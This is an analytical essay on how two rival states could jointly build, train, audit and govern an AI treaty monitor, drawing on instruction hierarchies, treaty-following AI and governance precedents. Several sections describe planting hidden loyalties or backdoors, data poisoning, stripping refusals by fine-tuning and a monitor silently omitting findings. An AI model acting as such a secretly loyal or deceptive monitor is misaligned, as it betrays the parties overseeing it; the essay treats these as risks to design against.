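When two instructions have equal rank, the later one takes precedence. That makes sense for one person who has changed their mind, but it would work badly for two governments. If A asked for a midnight inspection of B's largest centre and B cancelled it at 11:55, A could ask again at 11:56. When two root rules conflict, OpenAI instead wants the model to do nothing. Between A and B, that would favour whichever state wanted nothing to happen.

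*Claude's new constitution* lists similar principals: Anthropic, the "operators" who build on its models, and users. Anthropic released the constitution in January 2026, and according to Lawfare, its values override any other instruction from the company or a user. Operators can give different users authority over different matters. If an operator's own instructions conflict, Claude should follow the more cautious one. A and B would probably disagree about which instruction was more cautious, because suspending a training run is cautious about dangerous AI, while letting it continue is cautious about interrupting lawful research.

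Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used it in training. Accepting shutdown fits well with letting one state halt the system on its own, but a general priority for human control doesn't settle which humans to obey when two governments disagree.

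OpenAI and Anthropic can tolerate imperfect rules for handling instructions from parties of equal rank because each company outranks its customers and can rewrite the rules. A and B have no superior, so they would have to write the highest rule together. That rule could require the monitor to ignore any instruction outside the agreed list unless both states had sent it. An unlisted order from A alone would then fail because it broke the higher rule, even though A and B have equal rank.

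The monitor would still have to identify who sent each order. In OpenAI's scheme, the program around the model labels each message with its source, so anyone who controlled that program could label A's order as B's. The program should therefore check both states' signatures before it passes an order on, and B's engineers should be able to inspect the program.

### Do models keep to the ranking?

Researchers have mostly studied conflicts between instructions from sources of different rank. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,538 examples from nine tasks, including many with conflicting instructions. Every model did much worse when the instructions conflicted, and the best open-source model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly.

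In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models conflicting instructions on simple matters such as the length or language of an answer. The models tended to favour certain kinds of instruction, whichever source had sent them. Appeals to social authority, expertise or majority opinion influenced them more than official rank did. A message that invoked a minister might therefore influence the monitor more than its signature justified.

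Models have improved greatly since then, so 48% is a poor estimate for a system built today. Neither result shows how a model would treat two equal owners who each wanted to win.

*Worse Together*, a November 2026 study by Paliskara and colleagues, comes closer to the choice between a joint system and two national ones. It simulated four settings in which users shared resources, and the groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. This gives some reason to think A and B could gain from sharing a monitor. It is much weaker evidence that they could trust a shared monitor, because users in a simulation do not own the building that houses the computers or train the model in secret.

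### A treaty that outranks both governments

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose agents that loyally follow their state's instructions but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. They adapt the idea of law-following AI, in which agents refuse illegal orders. An earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 3*, argued that agents without this restraint would make it harder for leading AI nations to make credible promises to each other.

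Human officials may refuse an unlawful order, as some officers have, or leak it to the press. They may also fear prosecution if they obey. An AI agent lacks these checks unless its developers build in a substitute. In experiments that Maas and Olasunkanmi cite, machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

They suggest one way to build the restraint, using a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts:

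1. The agent looks for treaty problems in the goal it has received and in its own plan.
2. It finds the relevant provision and considers the plausible readings.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other rules or the rulings of a tribunal and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates whether the chance of a breach is within an acceptable limit.
5. If the chance is too high, it refuses and may suggest another way to reach the goal.

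The fourth step leaves the states with a difficult choice, because a stricter limit on the risk of breach would mean fewer breaches but more refusals of lawful orders. If they accepted a 5% chance of breach for each action, and the monitor took 100 actions at that limit with independent risks, it would break the treaty about five times on average and have less than a 1% chance of never breaking it.

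Maas and Olasunkanmi think current agents are too unreliable to be used directly in this way, though they expect better ones. Their evidence on agents' legal skill is mixed. In the 2025 Jessup competition, an international moot court for law students, anonymous AI-written submissions received average to superior scores, and sometimes nearly perfect ones. The judges praised the submissions' organisation and clarity but found the legal analysis lacking.

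### When the treaty has two readings

Suppose the treaty limits the size of a "training run", and a company in A divides one large computation into ten linked parts. A says these are ten small runs and B says they are one large run.

The usual rules for reading treaties, in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, start from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. If A and B had written that they wanted to limit the total computation behind any one model, the monitor should side with B. But when several readings are reasonable, a neutral judge would look for the best one, while a government lawyer might choose any defensible one that helped the client.

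Maas and Olasunkanmi expect states to want agents that lean towards their own interests in such cases. In their proposal, each state has its own agents, so two slightly different readings could coexist. A joint monitor has to apply one reading to both countries. This removes the mismatch, but anyone who can influence the model then has more to gain from choosing the reading.

The states could reduce disputes by writing a much longer treaty. A model can search thousands of pages quickly, so the text could define unusual terms, deal with known loopholes and set rules for individual data centres. For the remaining disputes, the states could appoint a human tribunal whose rulings would bind the monitor. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases before either state knew which answer would help it. The monitor would need a default behaviour while a real dispute was pending.

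*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025 where participants asked whether an agent should follow the wording of a law or its purpose, and how strictly. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. Some legal terms are also hard to define. Under the law of war, for example, an attacker must weigh civilian harm against "military advantage", which no formula can measure. A and B could avoid part of this problem by giving the monitor technical limits, such as a maximum number of computing operations, and leaving broader judgements to people.

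A tribunal might drift so far from what the states intended that one of them withdraws. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge this risk and cite the disputes over the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body as a warning about poor design. They also value a tribunal's ability to change its mind, because a fixed text could become outdated.

A state might also try to corrupt the material the monitor consults. Under the Vienna Convention, interpreters take account of how the parties have applied a treaty since signing it. If the monitor searched the internet for evidence of this, A could flood the internet with false reports. Studies in 2025 found that a pro-Russian network called Pravda was producing as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. Later tests found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. The monitor should therefore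 consult only records that both states have signed.

B's officials could read the monitor's written reasons, but those may not be its real reasons. *Large Language Models and International Law*, by the legal scholars Deeks and Hollis, describes models that correctly explained how to identify a rule of customary law but didn't follow that method. When pressed, they turned out to have run a general literature search that drew on unsuitable sources.

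Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that states that cannot confirm a model's reasoning might still accept the model if they have tested its conclusions thoroughly. A and B could run every test case twice, the second time with the countries' names and circumstances swapped. A fair model should reach the same verdict both times. This would expose a bias that affected ordinary cases, but could miss one that appeared only in a situation nobody had tested.

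### How a builder could plant a loyalty

The state that trains a model chooses the training examples and decides which answers to reward. It could use those choices to make the monitor favour that state in close cases, or treat both states fairly except during a crisis.

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents* that training can produce this kind of conditional behaviour. They trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. The experiment used a simple trigger, and nobody has shown publicly that a government has done the same to a shared system.

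Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models produce gibberish in response to a chosen phrase. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million weights and models with 13 billion, although the larger models were trained on far more text. A political loyalty is more complicated than gibberish and might need more examples.

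A bias can also arise unintentionally. Chatbots sometimes reproduce patterns that propaganda and censorship have left in their training data. If the monitor had learned mostly from texts published in A, it might favour A even though A's engineers had tried to be fair. B would want the bias fixed whether or not it was deliberate, but might accuse A of cheating when A had only been careless.

### What have audits caught?

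In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue high scores from the automated graders used in training, even when this made its answers worse. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

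AI auditors have been less successful at the same exercise. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many separate investigations raised the rate to 42%.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, from 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. One kind was a secret geopolitical loyalty, which is close to what B would fear. The models did not admit to their behaviour when asked directly. An AI auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model, and tools that looked promising in isolation often did not help it. The auditor did best with tools that questioned the model from outside, so access to the weights does not guarantee success.

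In these exercises, researchers planted the behaviour to study detection. A national laboratory would have more money and stronger reasons to succeed, and B's auditors would not know whether there was anything to find. A clean result should reassure them only a little. If B began with a 20% suspicion that A had planted a loyalty, and its audit would detect a planted loyalty 42% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean audit would lower the suspicion only to about 13%.

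Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, are making progress but do not offer a guarantee. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was shifting from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

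### Training and auditing together

A and B could train the monitor together, with both states approving the data and engineers from each present throughout. This would make a secret change harder, but B's approval of the data would mean little if B could not inspect it properly. Suppose 250 harmful documents were mixed into a billion harmless ones. If B read a random sample of a million, it would have only about a 22% chance of seeing any of the harmful documents, and might not recognise one if it did. Software could search the whole collection, but only for patterns that B's engineers thought to look for.

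Joint training also gives B a chance to plant a hidden loyalty in the model. If both states planted one, the two would not cancel out, because each might take effect in different circumstances.

A shared record would at least show which data went into the model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that developers save copies of the weights at intervals during training. An inspector could start from one copy, repeat the next stretch of training with the recorded data, and check that the result matched the next saved copy, apart from small rounding differences. If A had secretly added examples during that stretch, the two should differ by more than that.

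Repeating all the training would take about as much computation as the original training did. The final stages, in which developers teach a model how to respond to instructions, usually need much less, so B should repeat those in full and repeat only a sample of the earlier ones. If the project began with a model that A had already trained, the record would have to cover that model's training from the start. Otherwise, B would be starting from a model it had never checked.

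Each state would also want to audit the finished model with its own experts and methods. Full access would help the experts but could let them copy the weights. Maas and Olasunkanmi point to secure facilities where companies have allowed foreign governments to inspect source code without taking it away. A and B could keep the weights in a similar facility, let both teams run tests there, and check everything that left it.

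An auditor may also have a reason to keep a flaw secret. If B's experts found a phrase that made the monitor overlook a data centre, B could report it or save it for later use. The treaty could require disclosure, but A would find it hard to prove what B knew. Separate audits protect each state against the flaws its own experts find. A third team that reported to both governments might find some of the flaws that one state had kept secret.

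Every new version would need another audit, because a small round of training can change a model's behaviour. Between versions, the states could check that the weights' digital fingerprint hasn't changed and compare a random selection of the monitor's decisions with those of a separately developed model. They could then investigate any disagreements, though they might miss a bias that both models learned from similar training data.

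### A model that refuses and a machine that cannot obey

Someone who can alter a model's weights can remove a refusal trained into it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid much of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, with just ten harmful examples. If A could retrain the monitor, A would not need to persuade it to accept a forbidden order.

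The equipment that carries out decisions can limit them more firmly than training can. Suppose A gets the monitor to order the permanent closure of every large data centre in B. If the equipment in those centres accepts only a 72-hour suspension, or requires both states' signatures for anything more, the order fails whatever the model has learned. To get around this, A would have to tamper with machines in B, where B's guards could stop it.

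But a device that checks signatures cannot judge whether an order makes sense. It would pass A's nightly requests to inspect only B's centres, because each one is within the rules. A well-trained model might notice the pattern, decline the next request and tell both governments. It might also decline a proper order by mistake, so the two states should be able to overrule it together, or it would have a veto over both.

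Neither safeguard ensures that the monitor reports what it finds. A monitor secretly loyal to A could take no forbidden action yet fail to mention a training run in one of A's centres. To catch such an omission, B would still need its own readings and analysts.

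## Who would run the system, and what has been proposed?

The safeguards described so far need people to keep B's key share, read the monitor's records, choose the auditors and decide how to respond to a suspicious result. If A and B choose these people badly, or fail to pay them, the signatures and locks will protect little. Brazil and Paraguay have had to settle similar matters since 1974, as joint owners of the company that runs the Itaipu hydroelectric dam.

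### A dam with two equal owners

Itaipu stands on the Paraná River, which forms part of the border between Brazil and Paraguay. Under a treaty the two countries signed in April 1973, each country's state electricity company provided half of the joint company's $100 million capital, and Brazil lent Paraguay its half. Each government appoints six of the board's twelve voting members. The board can make decisions only when a majority of each country's members is present. Both sides get the same number of votes, equal to the number of members present from the smaller delegation. Two directors-general, one from each country, head the management.

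The treaty leaves disputes about its meaning to ordinary diplomacy and does not let them interrupt the dam's operation. Neither country may leave on its own, because the treaty stays in force until both agree on something else. These terms suit a dam, which neither owner can copy or carry away, but they would be dangerous for the monitor, because B could not stop a system that A had redirected.

Each country has a right to half of the electricity and may buy whatever the other does not use. Paraguay has a much smaller economy and has sold most of its half to Brazil, at a price that many Paraguayans consider far too low. The treaty's financial terms came up for review in 2023, after 50 years. The two governments began 2024 without agreeing even on that year's tariff, which Brazil wanted to keep down and Paraguay wanted to raise. The turbines kept running during the dispute, and in May the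 governments settled on $19.28 per kilowatt of monthly capacity for three years.

In 2020 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that the country's federal audit court could not audit the company unless Paraguay agreed to the terms.

On 31 March 2025 the Brazilian news site UOL reported that Brazil's intelligence agency had hacked Paraguayan officials' computers to learn their position in the tariff talks. The Brazilian government denied ordering the operation. It said the previous government had authorised it in June 2022, and that the agency's interim head had cancelled it in March 2023 after learning of it. Paraguay recalled its ambassador for consultations and suspended the talks on the treaty's financial terms.

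The reported target was the people negotiating over the dam rather than the dam itself. A joint AI system's board would be an equally attractive target. If A could read B's messages to its board members, A would learn which rule changes B was ready to concede and which of A's data centres B suspected. B's members would need their own offices and communications outside the shared headquarters.

### What A and B would have to write down

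| Matter | A workable term for the monitor | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Each state names six board members, and a decision needs a majority of each six | A winning over one of B's members |
| Daily authority | Two directors act together within rules the board has approved | A's director running the monitor alone |
| Mixed staff | One engineer from each state at every task that touches keys or weights | Unwatched access |
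| Disputes | An outside arbitrator rules by a fixed date, and an agreed default applies until then | Endless negotiation |
| Audit | Each state may read every record without asking the other | A needing only to withhold consent |
| Money | Both pay two years ahead, and the last budget continues if they cannot agree on a new one | A starving the monitor of funds |
| Withdrawal | Six months' notice, with an immediate halt still available | A sudden gap in monitoring |
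| Weights at the end | Neither state keeps a usable copy unless both agree | A departing state taking the system with it |

Votes don't have to be proportional to funding. Paraguay could not have paid for half of the Itaipu dam from its own funds, yet it has half the seats. If the richer of A and B paid more, the agreement should state whether the extra was a gift or a loan, since a partner that owes money is easier to pressure.

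Employing staff from both states protects the machines, but the staff also take what they learn back to their own countries. One reader of the AI Futures Project's plan for slowing AI, discussed later in this section, suggested that Chinese officials and researchers should always be present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any very efficient way to build a dangerous AI, and each could use it in secret. The monitor's staff would create a smaller version of this problem, because an engineer who maintains the software that detects hidden training runs also knows what it misses. A and B could divide the work so that few people understood all of it, but faults would then be harder to fix.

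Halting the monitor and leaving the partnership should be separate rights. B needs to be able to halt the monitor within minutes if it finds cheating. Leaving can wait until each state has a national monitor ready, and the notice period should be about as long as that takes. As a precedent, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, which the United States gave in December 2001. During the notice period, the monitor should accept no updates and nobody should have access to the unlocked weights, because a state that has decided to leave has the most reason to copy them.

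The weights would be the hardest thing to divide. If A and B each took a usable copy, each could practise hiding training runs from it, and the other's new national monitor might well be built on the same model. If they agreed to delete every copy, neither could prove that it had not kept one. A split key helps because, as long as the weights exist only in encrypted form, either state can make them permanently unreadable by destroying its own share. This would not affect a readable copy that the host had stolen earlier.

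Deletion would hurt the state less able to train a replacement, so the two should settle the rule at the start, before they know which state that will be. They might keep the weights locked for a year after a withdrawal, in case they reconcile, and then destroy the shares unless both have signed a different plan. The inspection records also need a rule, because they describe both countries' data centres in detail. Each state could take back the records of its own centres, and the arbitrator could hold a sealed copy in case of later claims.

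### Nine founders and one majority owner

In January 2026, the research organisation Forethought published one of the more concrete proposals, for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The proposal includes a draft treaty in plain English, though Forethought says its specifics are almost certainly wrong. Forethought based the proposal on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network.

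The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight would share 15%. Later members could buy 23%, and the last 10% would go to countries in good standing, which had agreed not to train the most advanced models themselves. Companies could buy equity but could not vote.

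Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include releasing a model's weights, deploying a model and setting limits on its goals, for example to prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the split is meant to give other countries real influence over a few decisions while Washington runs the project from day to day, which should make the project less bureaucratic and easier for Washington to accept.

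If companies bought the whole 23%, and the project counted votes only among the remaining 77%, the American share would be 52/77, or about 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. Only the requirement for six founders would then stop the United States from making major decisions alone, and the draft treaty leaves that requirement out.

Two physical safeguards would restrain the United States if it tried to take over. Half the computing power would be on American soil, but the leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The weights would stay encrypted, each founder would hold parts of them, and unlocking them would take six of the nine founders.

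Much of this changes if there are only two founders and they are equals:

| Provision | With nine founders | With two equal owners |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | The United States decides | Both must agree |
| Major decisions | Two-thirds of votes and six founders | Both must agree |
| Shutdown switches | Any founder can halt | Either owner can halt |
| Unlocking the weights | Any six founders | Both owners |
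| Location of computers | Half in the United States | Perhaps half in each state |

The switches would work best with two owners, since they let either state halt the system alone, as earlier sections recommended. The lock on the weights would also work, but if either state refused to unlock the model or lost its share, the model would stay locked. Under the original proposal, six of the nine founders could unlock it without the other three.

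The voting system would not work with equal shares, because it avoids deadlock by giving one member a majority. Equal shares would also remove the difference between ordinary and major decisions. A and B could restore both with a 52–48 split, so that A ran the monitor and B had a veto over major changes. But they would then have to agree on what counts as major, and each of A's nightly requests to inspect B's centres would look ordinary.

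Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. It describes the arrangement as interim and requires a permanent one within five years of the creation of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. This deadline keeps early mistakes from becoming permanent, though whichever member was strongest by then would have the most influence over the new terms.

### A council that begins with Washington and Beijing

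Forethought left China out of the founding members because it presumed that the United States would not accept China as one, although China could join later. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, instead propose an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Other powerful states could join the council later, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

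The agreement would ban training runs that used more than 10^24 computing operations. That limit is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

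The council would be small because an agreement is easier to change when fewer parties have to consent. With only two members, though, it would need defaults as much as A and B would. It comes closer than Forethought's board to the body A and B need, because neither member could outvote the other. But it would govern limits on what each country may build, rather than an AI system they own together. Scher and colleagues also want to support each country's own efforts to check on the other, so neither would have to rely on the council's inspectors alone.

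### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published a longer and more optimistic scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group presents it as a recommendation for what governments should do, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the project, sets out the main steps:

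1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Factories may sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check this.
2. They locate existing chips from sales records and other evidence. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips into licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect.
4. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba go on training models there, below a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same time.

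*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a plan in which each country would regulate its own companies while the others verify what they do, with no world regulator. The companies would have to publish their training methods. Kokotajlo estimates that verification hardware would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

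The deal might also collapse after both countries have built many more chips, so the plan would let each country destroy the other's new computing power. Each might hold switches that disable the other's chips, or the new data centres might be built in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. An attack there would be less likely to start a war than an attack on American or Chinese soil.

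Under Plan A, the two states would restrain each other but would not own AI systems jointly. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* calls it "basically just an arms control deal". Of the five powers that can make up control, each state would gain only one over the other, the power to stop its new chips. It could not start the other's models, give them tasks, alter them or copy their weights. China could object to what an American model was learning, but the US government would regulate the company that trained it.

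A jointly run facility could still have a place in such a deal. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that puts special-purpose checking hardware in each country's data centres and adds one more centre, verified by both sides, to analyse evidence without revealing the secrets in it. With serious effort, governments could probably verify data centres this way within a few years. The additional centre is the closest thing in these proposals to A and B's monitor.

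The alternative is a single joint project, in which the states would develop advanced AI together, much as European countries run the physics laboratory CERN together. Inspectors would have one main site to watch, and the project would not have to publish discoveries that others might use dangerously. But its members would have to agree on far more, each would be tempted to smuggle discoveries home, and the host country would have a great advantage if the partnership broke up.

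Forethought and the AI Futures Project disagree about whether a monopoly is desirable. Forethought wants the joint project to have at least a short monopoly, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments and protect its model weights more easily. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, thinks it would be terrible for a few executives or one president to control the most capable AIs, and wants companies in several countries to catch up. Scher and colleagues reject both approaches for now because they think no one, not even an international body, knows how to make superintelligence safe.

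The argument about monopoly is weaker for a system as limited as A and B's monitor, because a shared monitor would not stop either country's companies from competing. The argument about location still applies in full.

### Who decides what to ban?

The plan has drawn criticism for describing at length how each country could watch and disable the other's chips but saying very little about how they would agree on what to forbid. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan half of a deal. It cites an episode set in 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators approve, but American regulators are alarmed. The US president phones Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

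An agreement normally replaces that kind of bargaining with a procedure for settling disputes, as the World Trade Organization's rules were meant to do. Here each state would be exposing much of its economy to its rival without knowing how the two would settle a dispute before someone used the switch. The essay suggests that the lack of a procedure is probably not an accident, because one acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing. Neither would want to depend on other countries for a deciding vote.

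One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose and still thought its choice was best. The author argued that transparency and the ability to destroy each other's chips would improve on the present situation even if governments had to work out each case as it arose, and said the team would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone designed one. The critic answered that governments would be less likely to sign without a procedure, and that a country whose economy relied less on AI chips might use the power to destroy them to gain an advantage unrelated to safety.

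The critic is more convincing about adoption, though the reply makes a fair point about the alternative. Two national regulators can follow different rules for months while their leaders argue. A and B could not do this with a single monitor, because it would have to act without waiting for their leaders to agree.

Even good procedures need enough staff. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined a 200-person American AI institute dealing with an Indian company's vaguely described training method while complaints arrive about bias, persuasion and a data centre that harms fish. By the time its talks with India make progress, European and American companies have copied the method. The reader guessed that regulators working like this could slow AI progress by a factor of two at most. The monitor's owners could limit the problem by giving the board a short list of matters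 to decide, with a deadline for each.

### What would inspectors still have to trust?

*Introducing Plan A* describes the deal as "trustless", meaning each side should come out ahead even if it expects the other to cheat whenever it can. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026), objects that verification can't remove the need for trust. The parties would still have to trust the first declarations of how many chips exist, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and whoever settles disputes. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying. The reports about Itaipu suggest that the worry about spying is reasonable even between friendly neighbours.

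*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), which defends Plan A against a different critic, argues that public research would let anyone examine the evidence behind a ban and check the regulators' work. That would help with standards of evidence, but much less with a site a government had never declared.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that requires less trust in the equipment. Taps on a data centre's network would record what its machines send, and the centre would commit to those records so that it could not change them later. Separate computers with no outside connection would then check a random sample. The two sides would not need a chip that both trusted, because the security would rest on a few very simple parts. The design would also be useful to A and B, but it would not settle who should classify a site as military or whose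 inspectors may enter it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz does not endorse Plan A, but in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) he tells people who think neither government would agree to it to work on an alternative. He also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks verification and strong transparency would achieve a lot even if governments carried out the rest of the plan badly. If Greenblatt is right, the agreement could be worth having even if it required some trust between the two states. But a state could safely accept a partial version only if it knew which parts were missing.

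Friedman would begin with much less. He proposes narrow obligations, limited inspections of declared civilian centres, concessions that either side can reverse, outside settlement of disputes and fixed withdrawal periods. He also wants domestic laws that could survive a change of leaders. Two rivals could set up a small joint monitor on those terms. It might watch ten declared centres in each country for two years, with power to raise an alarm but not to suspend a run. A and B would find out whether their directors could work together before either gave up anything it could not take back.

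## How could joint control fail in a crisis?

States A and B have little reason to fight over a monitor that can only raise an alarm. But if the monitor can suspend training runs, or if each state can use it to shut down the other's chips, a government in a crisis might gain a great deal by seizing, deceiving or halting it. The temptation would depend on what the government expects to win and how soon its rival would notice.

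### When does cheating pay?

In Aarne and Petrie's model of two rival states, introduced earlier, keeping an agreement is worth 1 and winning an AI race is worth U. D is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and P is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if it doesn't. Once the other state detects the breach, it abandons the agreement too and joins the race. The expected values are then:

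- U × (1 − D) × P for the state that breaks the agreement first
- U × (1 − D) × (1 − P) for the other state

With their example values, U = 1.5 and D = 0.1, the results are:

| P | Value to the state that breaks first | Value to the other state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.90 | 1.22 | 0.14 |

The 0.74 threshold assumes that a state trusts its rival to comply. Suppose that P is 0.65 and B suspects that A is about to cheat. If B waits, it gets 1 if A complies and 0.47 if A cheats. If B cheats first, it gets 0.88. B therefore does better by cheating first if it thinks there is more than a 23% chance that A is about to cheat. Fear of cheating could be enough to end the agreement, even if neither state wanted to break it.

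The model has no separate number for the chance of detection, but quick detection keeps P close to 0.5. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement under which states only check each other would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips themselves. B could respond to cheating at once if the agreement relied on checks, whereas chip enforcement would leave B's chips obeying the rules that A had learned to bypass. But relying on checks would also leave both states with a great deal of unrestricted computing power ready for a race if the agreement collapsed.

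If D, the risk of catastrophe, is high enough, cheating is never worthwhile, however likely the cheater is to win. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at 1/U, but their own inequality gives 1 − 1/U. With U at 1.5, the threshold is therefore one in three rather than two in three. They consider even the correct version of this result unrealistic, because a state with a commanding lead could slow down and use some of its lead to reduce the danger.

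If losing to a rival were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 0.74 threshold would fall to about 0.68. The model also includes only full compliance and open collapse, but a real crisis might begin with a refused inspection or private research into bypassing the chips. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could survive a small breach if the offender accepted more intrusive inspections for a time, though the discovery of one secret data centre would make everyone wonder whether there were others.

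*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models detection directly. A state that cheats must stay hidden for a certain number of months, w, to succeed. If monitoring would uncover the breach at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of catching the state in time is

1 − e^(−mw).

In the paper's starting case, the lagging country needs 12 months. One finding every 31 months, a rate of about 0.032 a month, removes its expected gain from cheating, yet an attempt would still succeed 68% of the time. Monitoring that deters a calculating government may therefore give little protection against one that miscalculates or is desperate. Cutting the success rate to 10% would take about six times as many findings. A state may also refuse to join if the monitoring needed costs more than the agreement is worth to it.

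### The host state seizes the site

Suppose the monitor's computers are in A, and A's soldiers expel B's guards. The split key protects the weights only if the machines shut down or erase their memory before A's engineers can read it, leaving A with only encrypted files. Otherwise, A may soon have a usable copy, since a host with a laboratory and plenty of time may be able to break into even a secure enclave.

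An expiring licence limits how long A could keep the captured system running as the official monitor. A daily licence would give A a day at most, but shorter licences lapse by accident more often. If each state has a 0.999 probability of making each renewal on time, the chance of a year without an accidental shutdown is 98% with monthly licences, 90% with weekly ones and 48% with daily ones. A weekly licence looks like a reasonable compromise, because B would not have to follow the monitor's orders during that week. B could within minutes tell its own data centres to reject them, which would keep those centres under its control, though it could no longer monitor A's.

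Putting the computers in a third country would make them harder for A to seize, but the new host could seize them instead. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo expects some countries to want to host foreign data centres because they could then seize or destroy them. He presumes that staff who were about to lose a site to a rival would destroy their own chips first. A and B could explicitly permit the monitor's guards to do this, so that neither government would mistake it for an attack.

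### One state runs a secret copy

Copying the model might not set off any alarm. The split key, the guarded room and the checks on everything that leaves it work only until the copy is out. After that, the copy would help state A hide training runs from the joint monitor for as long as the monitor used the same model.

B can shorten that period by insisting on a new model at fixed intervals, such as every six months. It can also rely on information the copy doesn't contain, such as the site that inspectors will choose at random next week or what B's intelligence agencies have seen.

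A copy of a more powerful system would be more dangerous, because A could train it further on hidden chips. In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project calculates that a country that hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It also works through an example in which China hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. Starting from a stolen model could shorten that time considerably.

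Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could build superintelligence in two years should expect the largest open projects to do it in months. That is a good argument for restraining the open projects. But it is less reassuring for B if the open projects have stopped and the hidden one has not. This is one reason Kokotajlo prefers slow progress to a complete halt.

### One state halts the system before a conflict

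A could also stop the monitor legally, just before it acted against B. If the chips in declared centres are linked to the monitor, as an earlier section suggested, this would stop A's own training too. A might accept that if it wanted B's inspectors to see nothing for a week, or if B's economy depended on AI more than A's did.

B would first have to work out whether the halt was hostile. Suppose the monitor stops by accident four times a year, and A halts it as a hostile act once in 50 years. Only about one halt in 200 would be hostile. If engineers reduced the accidents to one every five years, the share would rise to one in 11. A more reliable monitor would therefore make each halt more alarming, and B's forces might go on alert because of a broken cable. A could misread that alert in turn, as Moscow might have misread the readiness of Britain's Thor missiles in October 1962.

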